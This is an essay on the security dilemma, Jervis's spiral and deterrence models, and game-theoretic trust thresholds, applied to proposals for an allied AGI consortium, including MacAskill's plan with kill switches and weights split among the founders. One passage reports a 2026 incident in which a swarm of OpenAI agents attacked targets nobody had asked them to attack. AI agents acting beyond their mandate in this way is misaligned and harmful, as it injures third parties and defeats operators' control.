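# The spiral and deterrence models applied to an allied AGI consortium

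## The security dilemma and the proposals for an allied AGI project

Under proposals for an allied AGI consortium, the United States and other democracies would build artificial general intelligence together, without China as a founder. Supporters expect the combined chips, money and talent to produce a lead so large that China would accept limits on its own work. Critics expect the Chinese government to see a threat and race to match it. The disagreement is about how governments interpret one another's preparations, a problem that scholars of international relations have studied since the early Cold War as the security dilemma.

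Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well. Some writers also require that it do the work more cheaply than people. On either definition, AGI could do the work of doctors, engineers, weapons designers, intelligence analysts and AI researchers. Because it could do AI research, many of the writers discussed below expect the first AGI to speed up the building of its successors, so that a short lead might grow into a very long one.

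### What the security dilemma is

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. It arises from international anarchy, the absence of any government above the states that could enforce their promises or rescue one of them from attack. Anarchy in this sense can include long periods of calm, but each government still has to provide for its own defense, which requires guessing what the others want. It can count another country's ships and watch its army bases, but it can't directly observe the aims of that country's leaders. A hostile government has reason to describe itself as peaceful, and peaceful leaders may lose office to hostile ones. Most means of defense can also be used to attack.

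The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He argued that groups living without a common authority fear that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire power to protect themselves. The others then feel less secure and arm in turn, and the first group sees its fear confirmed. Herz held that uncertainty about a neighbor's intentions is enough to start this cycle, even if no one has an aggressive instinct.

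The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar conclusion by a more psychological route in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He described a "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, that both sides of a quarrel feel. Each government feels its own fear vividly, but because it knows it means no harm, it cannot see why the other side should be afraid. It therefore takes the other side's arming as proof of bad intent. Butterfield thought this could lead to a great war between two powers that both wanted to avoid one.

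If Butterfield is right, leaders can ease the problem by trying to see themselves as their rivals see them. The circle Herz describes is harder to escape, because a government may fully understand its rival's fear and still not dare to disarm first.

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914 is a common illustration of the security dilemma. Britain imported much of its food and relied on a dominant fleet to keep the sea lanes open. The same fleet could cut Germany off from overseas trade, and from 1898 Germany built its own battle fleet. A strong German fleet across the North Sea threatened Britain's imports, so Britain built more ships. Historians still argue over how far the German government wanted safety and how far it wanted to displace Britain. The political scientist Robert Jervis later set out a spiral model for adversaries who mainly want safety and a deterrence model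 for an adversary who wants gains. The distinction matters for policy because the two models imply opposite responses.

### The "entente" of 2024 and its critics

The idea of an allied AI project reached a wide audience in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the US government would end up in charge of the effort to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He wanted close allies to be part of that effort and cited the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb, as a precedent.

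Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related strategy that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, calling it an "entente". In the central passage, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes in a reply, *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei describes a coalition of democracies that secures the supply chain for powerful AI, scales up quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for any country that backed the coalition's strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Amodei does not say in the passage whether the members would train one system together or leave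 the work to companies.

Tegmark objects that if the West pursues the entente, it "virtually guarantees that China will too", and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He also argues that nobody knows how to control AI smarter than people, so both sides lose if either builds it. He calls this a suicide race, in contrast to an arms race, whose winner at least ends up better off than the loser. Instead, he proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards for its own sake, hold back AGI until someone can show that it is controllable, and build only AI that people can direct toward specific goals.

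Only the first part of this is a claim about China, and Tegmark asserts it without evidence about how Beijing makes decisions. The second part would count against the entente even if China did nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, relies on the second point in its answer to Aschenbrenner. It quotes his admission that reliable control of AI much smarter than people "is an unsolved technical problem", and concludes that Washington might do better to seek global limits. An advocate of the entente can accept the danger and still reply that China would run the same risk with less care if it reached AGI first. This assumes that China would keep going whatever the democracies did. If the Chinese effort is largely a response to the American one, the reply is much weaker.

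### Amodei's position in 2026

In his later writing, Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI but changes his advice on speed. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own citizens. He allowed far more abroad, and urged democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". In May his company, Anthropic, argued in a paper on the United States and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power.

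By September he was calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
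- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they lead by six months, they can delay for six months to work on safety before the Chinese projects catch up. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" because Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they escaped those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

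On this reasoning, anything that lengthens the lead also gives more time for safety. Amodei therefore wants to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, summarizes his aim as giving democracies the largest possible advantage over autocracies. Yet he also writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and China's foreign ministry responded to the essay with an accusation of fearmongering.

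Two critics have pointed to a tension between those aims. In a letter to a Singapore newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci grants that the export controls may be sound but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has labeled it a grave danger. He would rather start from a shared vulnerability, as in the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei himself mentions. Bauschard raises a harder problem. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he points out that Chinese leaders could see a large American lead as a closing window. For Beijing, the months that Amodei counts as a safety margin would be the time left to act before the gap becomes permanent. This is Herz's circle applied to AI, and it can arise even if Amodei wants the lead only for the sake of caution.

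Amodei published a sequel on November 30, 2026, with an outline for legislation. He still rejected a full stop, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Neither the sequel nor the original contains a plan for a joint laboratory. Under his second step, rival companies would agree on rules while each kept building its own models.

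### MacAskill's design

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most detailed plan for a consortium in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that developed the first global satellite communications network. It is the running example here because it is specific enough to examine clause by clause.

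MacAskill wants the project to hold at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development so that it can slow down or pause at dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time. He also wants to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. To get well ahead of everyone else, the project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control is worth it.

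The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill imagines that a few of the smaller democracies would first form a coalition and then bargain with the United States. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders, despite its place in the chip industry, to make China more likely to take part, and leaves China off because he presumes the United States would not accept it. Both could join later as non-founding members.

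Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, and companies could buy non-voting shares.

A simple majority settles ordinary business, so the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. They include:

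- the choice of company to build the AI
- limits on the goals and rules that its developers give it
- when to deploy a model or release it
- whether to turn away a willing applicant
- whether an outside country is in good standing

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other shareholders together have only 48 percent of the votes, so they cannot pass a major decision against American wishes. Any four founders can also block one. China could buy at most the 23 percent on offer, which is less than the more than one-third it would need to block a decision on its own. The draft treaty that MacAskill appends is looser because it requires two-thirds of the votes but not the separate agreement of the founders.

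Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that shut the centers down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. MacAskill says explicitly that these measures are meant to protect the allies against the United States seizing the data centers once AGI exists. China would have neither a kill switch nor a share of the weights unless the founders chose to extend the arrangement.

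The terms for countries outside the founding group depend on whether they train large models of their own. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) and allows the project to change it later.

| Status | Conditions | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Invests in the project; trains models above the line only with its approval and under its oversight | Votes and profits in proportion to its stake; the right to buy frontier chips; all the benefits of good standing |
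| Non-member in good standing | Has verifiably not tried to train a model above the line without permission; has made no cyberattacks or other aggressive moves against members | A fraction of the profits; cheap but restricted access to the project's models; trade in AI products; a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty; a fair share of newly valuable resources |
| Not in good standing | Fails either condition | None of these benefits, and no AI-related trade |

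MacAskill intends the benefits to give outsiders a reason not to steal the model, race or take military risks. China would have to give up a lot to get them. Its companies already build powerful models, which The Korea Times notes are by some measures as capable as American ones. To be in good standing, China would have to stop independent work at the frontier in return for promises from a body the United States largely controls. If China refused, MacAskill would have the chip-producing countries commit to withhold supplies, and he names China and Russia as possible targets.

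He also says openly that the plan would appeal to Washington because it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". In its summary of a companion note, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of the research that includes the plan, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The note's recommendations include interim rules, large benefits for non-participants and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. A Chinese official who read the series would see both the proposed reassurances and the reasons China might need them.

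MacAskill compares his proposed consortium with a global project under the United Nations. He finds the UN version less feasible, more prone to deadlock in the Security Council and likely to need more concessions to authoritarian countries. But he acknowledges that his own plan is less legitimate and less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". Elsewhere he says the consortium would reduce races. Both can be true because a monopoly would end competition among the members' own companies but would not determine how a large country outside it responds. He does not estimate how likely a race with China would be, or say how high that risk would have to be to outweigh the consortium's benefits.

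He calls the plan work in progress from a line of research he does not currently intend to continue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He favors an international project only tentatively, and his main stated worries are bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power.

### What exists now

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known allied AGI consortium. Competing companies build the leading American models. President Trump has opposed calls to slow down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins". This is an argument for an American lead and does not address sharing control with allies.

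Existing cooperation falls well short of a joint AGI project. Pax Silica, a US-led pact dating from December 2025, covers supply chains for minerals, chips and computing, but its members do not train a common model. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) recommends that middle powers pool their resources to balance the two leading countries. The same article puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, five times China's 15 percent, and the European Union's at about 5 percent. Allies would add little computing power to a consortium and would mainly contribute skilled people, money and control over the machines that make chips.

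Nobody has observed how China responds to an allied AGI project. Any claim about its response is an inference from theory and from how China has treated other allied projects that excluded it.

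## How the spiral model and the deterrence model work

Robert Jervis set out the two models in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Both explain how a government can bring on a war through a policy that it expected to keep the peace. In the spiral model, the government applies pressure, wrongly expecting it to calm a rival that is in fact frightened. In the deterrence model, the government makes concessions, wrongly expecting them to satisfy a rival that wants gains. Jervis called the second model only "deterrence". Later authors added "model" because theories of deterrence in general do not need all the assumptions that he grouped under that name.

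### The spiral model

The spiral model begins with two neighboring states that want safety. Each would leave things as they are if it could trust the other to do the same. If state A enlarges its army as a precaution, state B arms in response. This starts the circle that Herz described, in which A concludes from B's buildup that its own was too small and arms further.

In the spiral model, the dispute between two states grows as they arm. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a course on American foreign policy, an angry or frightened state may adopt wider aims, or become readier to fight for the aims it already had. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. The model favors conciliation because the cycle can stop before war if one government sees that the other is afraid and offers a reassurance that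 the other believes.

Jervis drew on Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who wrote equations for arms races. In a simple version, *x* and *y* are the arms of two similar states, and each changes its arms at this rate:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = kx − ay + g*

Here *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to the other's arms, *a* measures how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is its standing grievance against the other. If *a* is larger than *k*, the race levels off when each state holds *g/(a − k)*. With *a* = 1 and *g* = 10, two states that ignored each other's arms (*k* = 0) would each stop at 10 units. If *k* were 0.5, each would stop at 20, at twice the cost and with the same balance. If *k* is larger than *a*, the race has no stopping point. Richardson said in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960) that the equations describe what "people would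 do if they did not stop to think". Much of Jervis's chapter is about why leaders who do stop to think may still behave this way.

### Why a frightened state looks hostile

The main reason, in Jervis's account, is the blindness that Butterfield described. Leaders who know they are peaceful assume that the rival knows it too. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) cites Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, describing the views of the senator he then worked for. Perle said that if Washington was unsure of Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms. It would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive, and would lose only money if it was peaceful. Perle did not consider that the weapons might make a peaceful Soviet Union less peaceful.

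The same assumption distorts how leaders interpret events afterward. As American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene in self-defense because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Jervis later wrote that Mao Zedong acted because he believed that American troops north of the 38th parallel would menace China. Indian leaders had understood the Chinese view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, they saw the attack as unprovoked and gave up on cooperation.

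The MIT OpenCourseWare handout breaks the error into steps using attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain behavior. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They blame the aggressiveness they do notice on circumstances, and above all on the rival. They then assume that the rival knows all this, so they can easily conclude that it is bluffing and will back down if someone stands up to it. Leaders who reason this way respond to the rival's fear with more pressure.

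According to Jervis, two further habits make matters worse. Governments tend to see a threat in actions that a neutral observer would call at least partly cooperative, as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did with the Soviet arms cuts of the mid-1950s. People also notice dramatic events, such as a crisis or a new weapon, but may barely notice a friendly step. American officials, for example, drew few conclusions from Soviet agreement to the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the occupation of Austria, or from the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Finland.

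Individual psychology is only one possible cause of a spiral. The handout also mentions schoolbooks that leave out the injuries a nation has done to others, so that its citizens cannot see why foreigners might fear it. Another cause is the mistaken belief that other states give in to threats and join the stronger side, when they more often band together against it. A spiral may also involve no mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and describes one type in which a state knowingly takes measures for its own safety that also threaten others. This type is close to Herz's version of the security dilemma.

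Jervis thinks that governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He supports this with many cases, most of them from conflicts, but he acknowledges that scholars study wars and crises far more than quiet relationships, so they know little about how accurately governments perceive each other when things go well.

### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model one state wants to keep what it has and the other wants more. The political scientist Charles Glaser lists the assumptions that set the model apart from deterrence theory in general. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, they are:

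- The adversary is highly expansionist.
- The two states have few interests in common.
- The adversary understands that the defender has no designs on it.
- The adversary takes concessions as a sign of weakness.
- A state that gives way on one issue loses credibility on the others.

The models differ most on the third assumption. In the spiral model, each government wrongly assumes that its rival knows it is peaceful, whereas in the deterrence model the rival does know this.

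In the deterrence model, concessions invite further demands. Suppose the rival claims a border province and says it wants nothing else. The defender hands the province over, hoping to remove a grievance. The rival knows that it wants more, and it usually assumes the defender knows this too. It also knows that the defender is not a threat, so the only reason it can see for the concession is that the defender was afraid to fight. The rival therefore makes a larger demand and backs it with a threat.

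Eventually the defender stops making concessions and threatens to fight. Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that a threat can fail if the two sides disagree about how much it would hurt or how likely it is to be carried out. The rival may understand the harm, but after the earlier concessions it expects that the defender will probably back down. The rival goes ahead, the defender fights, and the result is a war that the defender might have prevented by standing firm earlier. In this model, war starts only if the defender misjudges what the rival wants and the rival then misjudges whether the defender will fight.

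Conceding to a strong state is more dangerous than conceding to a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced the concession. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds that giving in to an illegitimate claim suggests a wider weakness than giving in to a fair one. A concession is also more dangerous if it helps the rival take something else. A state that gains a province with arms factories or mountain defenses can do more, so its aims may grow even if they were modest before.

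### Opposite advice from the same facts

If a rival deployed new missiles a year after we deployed ours, an adviser who holds the spiral model would say that our missiles frightened the rival, and would recommend reassurance or a mutual limit. An adviser who holds the deterrence model would say that the rival is testing us, and would recommend more missiles. The two would disagree in the same way about the restrictions on chip sales to China that Amodei wants to keep.

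A policy's failure does not necessarily settle the argument. If pressure makes the rival more hostile, the second adviser can say that the pressure was too weak, and if a concession leads to a new demand, the first can say that the concession came too late. According to the handout, the choice between threats and inducements does not always matter, because sometimes either would work and sometimes neither would. The choice is crucial when one would work and the other would make things worse.

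Rising tension alone does not show that the spiral model is right. Relations between the United States and Japan steadily worsened through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis argues that this escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict, in which Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than allow that dominance. Historians have disagreed in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet holds that Britain and France blundered into it over an insignificant dispute. Geoffrey Blainey answers that mastery of North America was at stake from the start, and that the fighting began on a small scale because each side expected an easy victory.

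### The First World War

The origins of the First World War are the standard example of the spiral model. Britain, France and Russia drew together partly out of fear of Germany, and German leaders saw this as encirclement. Germany armed in response, which drew the three countries closer together. By July 1914 German leaders believed their position would worsen the longer they waited, and a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia became a war among the great powers.

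British officials had argued about German aims years before. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office warned in a memorandum that German conduct was consistent with a bid for supremacy in Europe and that Britain should resist it firmly. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the department's senior official, replied that Germany was a touchy newcomer with some reasonable claims, and asked his colleagues to consider how Britain's sprawling empire must look to foreigners. Crowe's view prevailed, and Jervis writes that scholars still cannot be sure it was correct.

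The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had pursued expansion and willingly risked a general war for it. Others, such as Christopher Clark in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread the responsibility more widely. If Fischer is right, 1914 seems a poor example of two peaceful sides misreading each other. Glaser points out that evidence of German expansionism is not enough to refute the spiral model, because a frightened state may try to expand to feel safe. A critic would also have to show that something other than insecurity drove Germany's interest in war.

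Jervis thinks the origins of the First World War only partly support the spiral model. He suspects that the misjudgments of July 1914 were not crucial, since Germany would probably have fought even if it had known that Britain would come in. He is also unsure that a kinder British view of Germany would have led to peace. Germany's strength and restlessness made it dangerous whatever it wanted, and Britain could not risk letting it win another war in Europe. He thinks the most important mistake was the leaders' failure to foresee four years of slaughter. If they had foreseen it, they would probably have preferred to make concessions.

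### The appeasement of Germany

The standard example of the deterrence model comes from the 1930s. Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, in breach of its treaties, and annexed Austria in March 1938. That September, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Six months later, German troops occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. He invaded Poland on September 1, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

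The British government misread Hitler partly because of what it had learned from 1914. Jervis notes that governments seldom believe a rival is acting out of fear of them, and that Britain in the 1930s was an exception. It thought German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, so in effect it applied the spiral model to a greedy state.

Historians disagree about how much of British policy came from that misreading. After the British archives opened in the late 1960s, revisionist historians stressed how few choices Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had, given Britain's weak air defenses, limited money and exposed empire. They saw appeasement as a response to this weakness more than as a theory about Hitler. R. A. C. Parker replied in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) that Chamberlain had alternatives, including a closer alliance against Germany, and chose not to take them.

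Historians also disagree about whether firmness would have kept the peace. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would still have had to fight, but they would have done so earlier, when they could have won more easily. He finds hardly any account of Hitler on which deterrence could have worked, apart from A. J. P. Taylor's, which describes an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way. The 1930s therefore support the deterrence model's claim that concessions are dangerous better than its claim that strength prevents war.

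### Jervis's answer

Jervis concluded that the two camps disagreed about the adversary and did not really hold rival theories of international politics. He had already made this point in 1968 about the argument over the Soviet Union, which he traced to "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions" and not to differences over values or method. Someone who thinks Soviet leaders are afraid will recommend reassurance, and someone who thinks they want gains will recommend firmness. The same person could consistently recommend reassurance toward one country and firmness toward another.

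The hard part is finding out what the adversary wants. Jervis mentions that governments have sometimes just asked. British officials often discussed asking Hitler, and the United States asked Stalin shortly after the Second World War. But a hostile government can lie. Even access to its private discussions would not solve the problem, because a government that knew about the access could use it to deceive.

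Because mistakes are likely, Jervis recommends policies that do not fail disastrously if a government has misjudged its rival. The government should be firm enough to discourage a greedy state while credibly reassuring a frightened one. He admits that neither scholars nor governments have worked out how to do this. He also does not say how confident a government should be in its rival before it chooses restraint, a question that later theorists answered with formal models.

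### A rival that is both insecure and greedy

In Jervis's models the adversary is either afraid or greedy. Glaser treats fear and greed as separate qualities, so a state can have either, both or neither. He defines greed as a desire to expand for reasons other than safety. Each quality is a matter of degree, but a simple table shows which cases the models cover.

| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
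| **Not greedy** | Has no strong reason to challenge others | The adversary in the spiral model |
| **Greedy** | The adversary in the deterrence model | Missing from both models |

Glaser considers the insecure greedy state the most important case that the two models omit. Pressure may deter such a state from expanding, but it also adds to the state's fear. A less secure state may be less willing to compromise, take more risks in a crisis, or see more reason to attack before its position gets worse. Concessions can ease its fear but also suggest that further demands would succeed. The two motives can also become hard to separate, because a government may use insecurity as an excuse for greedy actions and come to believe the excuse, or fail to notice that its own greed led other states to form the alliance it fears.

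One way out is to prepare for defense without gaining much ability to attack. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even if a state adopts it alone. It makes conquest harder and gives the rival less to fear. Such a strategy is not always possible, and the military benefits of competition sometimes outweigh the political harm.

Glaser also questions the idea that an adversary responds like a single person. A country's policy may change because a different group gains power, even if nobody has changed their mind. Foreign pressure can help hard-liners win the argument at home. Moderates might explain the pressure as a reaction to their own country's earlier buildup, but they will struggle to keep persuading people if their country shows restraint and the other side does not soon do the same.

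### Can there be a security dilemma with a hostile state?

Randall Schweller thinks theorists of the security dilemma leave out the aggressive states that cause conflict. In "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias" (1996), he argued that if every state wanted only security, and all of them knew it, they would have nothing to fear. If one of them is arming for conquest, the others are right to be afraid, and their arming is an ordinary response to aggression. Shiping Tang's definition in "The Security Dilemma" (2009) is similar in that a security dilemma exists only if neither side has malign intentions. When one side is malign, the two states may still respond to each other's hostility round after round, but Tang would not call that a security dilemma.

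The usual reply is that governments have to act before they know what kind of state they face. A peaceful country may have the same information whether its neighbor is peaceful or a hidden aggressor, and it must decide whether arming will protect it or provoke that neighbor. A second reply is that a state can be both greedy and insecure, as Glaser describes. An opponent's defenses can still frighten such a state and make war more likely.

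Both replies are sound, but Schweller and Tang still have an important point. Reassurance can remove the fear between two security seekers and leave them little to fight over, but if one side is greedy, the conflict will continue after the fear is gone. Calling every arms race a security dilemma therefore assumes, before looking at the evidence, that a settlement was available.

Jervis came close to their view when he reexamined the Cold War in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). If it was one, he argues, the records should show that leaders on both sides regretted the conflict and welcomed ways to stabilize the existing order, and that fear of exploitation was the main obstacle to agreement. He found this fairly true of the United States, which would gladly have frozen the situation at the end of the Second World War, but much less true of the Soviet Union. Stalin pressed for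 gains in Iran and Turkey, and he approved North Korea's attack on the South once he was convinced that the Americans would not resist. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. His successors believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along.

Fear also did not have the effects the spiral model predicts. Jervis finds that it often made leaders more careful, most clearly in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when neither side pushed as hard as it could have. He concludes that the root of the Cold War was "a clash of social systems" and that even the best diplomacy would probably not have ended it early.

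Jervis does find security dilemmas within the Cold War. After the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union could answer any nuclear attack with one of its own, both governments built weapons mainly because they feared falling behind. In Europe, the Soviet Union kept a large army organized for attack, although Jervis sees no sign that its leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States expanded its nuclear options in response. A defensive Soviet posture would have made both sides safer.

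Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might give up expansion in return for safety but cannot find terms that make both feel safe. Each may need the larger army to feel safe, for instance, or regard the other's political system as a danger in itself. A state that feels safe only when it is stronger prefers an advantage to mutual restraint, so it is not a security seeker, even though fear drives it. Jervis says that trying to conciliate such a state can be as useless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. American policy in the Cold War was somewhat like this, because Washington's motives were defensive but it came to think it could be safe only if Soviet power shrank.

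Whether an aim looks offensive or defensive can also depend on how far back one traces it. Jervis took recent scholarship to suggest that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to increase pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which sounds offensive. But Khrushchev seems to have wanted that pressure to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which are largely defensive goals.

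Jervis's conclusion startled the historian Francis Gavin, who recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he asked Jervis at their first meeting what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not. Jervis wrote in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years about whether each side's search for security had driven the Cold War.

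## How much mistrust is enough to start a race

Jervis left open how confident a government should be in its rival before it chooses restraint. Later theorists used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to express the required confidence as a probability. This probability rises with what a government would lose by holding back alone and falls with what it would gain from mutual restraint. The political scientist Andrew Kydd did much of this work, and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, have built related models of a race to AGI.

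### The game behind both models

Two states each choose to restrain themselves or to compete, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose the allies have announced a consortium. For China, restraint might mean keeping its AI work within agreed limits, and competing might mean a crash program to build AGI. For the allies, restraint might mean accepting similar limits and not using their lead to coerce China. There are four possible results:

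| | The other restrains | The other competes |
|---|---|---|
| **I restrain** | *R* (both restrain) | *S* (I alone restrain) |
| **I compete** | *T* (I alone compete) | *P* (both compete) |

Each letter is a number for how much a state values an outcome. Every state in this game ranks *S* last and *P* just above it, so a state that expects its rival to compete will compete too. A security seeker ranks *R* above *T* because it prefers mutual restraint to an advantage, while a greedy state ranks *T* above *R*.

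Two security seekers are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A hunter stays only if he trusts the others to stay. The game between two states has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Both states restrain themselves in one and compete in the other. Both prefer mutual restraint, but fear can keep them competing, as in the spiral model.

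Two greedy states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by competing whatever the other does, so they race even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. More trust would not prevent the race, because a greedy state that was sure its rival would hold back would take advantage of that restraint.

In the deterrence model, a security seeker faces a greedy state that competes whatever the other side does, so the security seeker should compete too. A threat can still work if the greedy state expects a punishment large enough to push *T* below *R*. It will then prefer mutual restraint for as long as it believes the threat.

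### The trust threshold

A government usually doesn't know which of these games it is in. It knows its own preferences but has to guess its rival's. Suppose a security seeker believes that the other side will restrain itself with probability *p*. Its average payoffs are:

*Restrain: pR + (1 − p)S*

*Compete: pT + (1 − p)P*

Restraint is at least as good when *p(R − T)* is no smaller than *(1 − p)(P − S)*. *R − T* is what the state gains by restraining itself when the other side does the same, and *P − S* is what it loses by restraining itself when the other side competes. Solving for *p* gives the trust threshold:

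*p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))*

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured Beijing's payoffs. Let *R* = 4, *T* = 3 and *P* = 2, and vary only the payoff from restraining while the other side races.

| What happens to a state that restrains alone | *S* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A secure nuclear force softens the loss | 1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| It suffers a serious loss | 0 | 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 |
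| The rival's AGI monopoly is ruinous | −10 | 12/(12 + 1) = 0.92 |

In all three rows, China is a security seeker that likes mutual restraint best. In the last row, it would race even if it thought the allies were 90 percent likely to hold back. So if China raced, that would not show that it wanted domination.

Experts disagree about which row is closest to the truth. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls defeat in the AGI race "fatal" for the loser. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance.

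The threshold also depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a one-sided advantage. If *T* were 3.9 and *S* were 0, the threshold would be 0.95. A security seeker that only slightly prefers mutual restraint would therefore need to be almost certain that the other side will hold back before doing so itself.

To use the formula, Beijing needs to estimate the probability that the allies will restrain themselves. The simplest assumption is that security seekers always restrain themselves and greedy states always compete, so the probability of restraint equals the probability that the allies are security seekers, which is what Kydd means by trust. But a security seeker may compete out of fear. Suppose Beijing is 80 percent sure that the allies are security seekers but thinks that one in four security seekers would be too afraid of China to hold back. The probability of restraint is then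 only 0.60, below the threshold of 0.67. Each government therefore has to consider how much the other trusts it, as in Herz's circle. The assumption also ignores greedy states that hold back for a while to appear trustworthy.

### An exclusive project as evidence

The announcement of a consortium would give Beijing evidence about the allies' motives. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, it should increase Beijing's mistrust only to the extent that greedy states are more likely than security seekers to form such a project.

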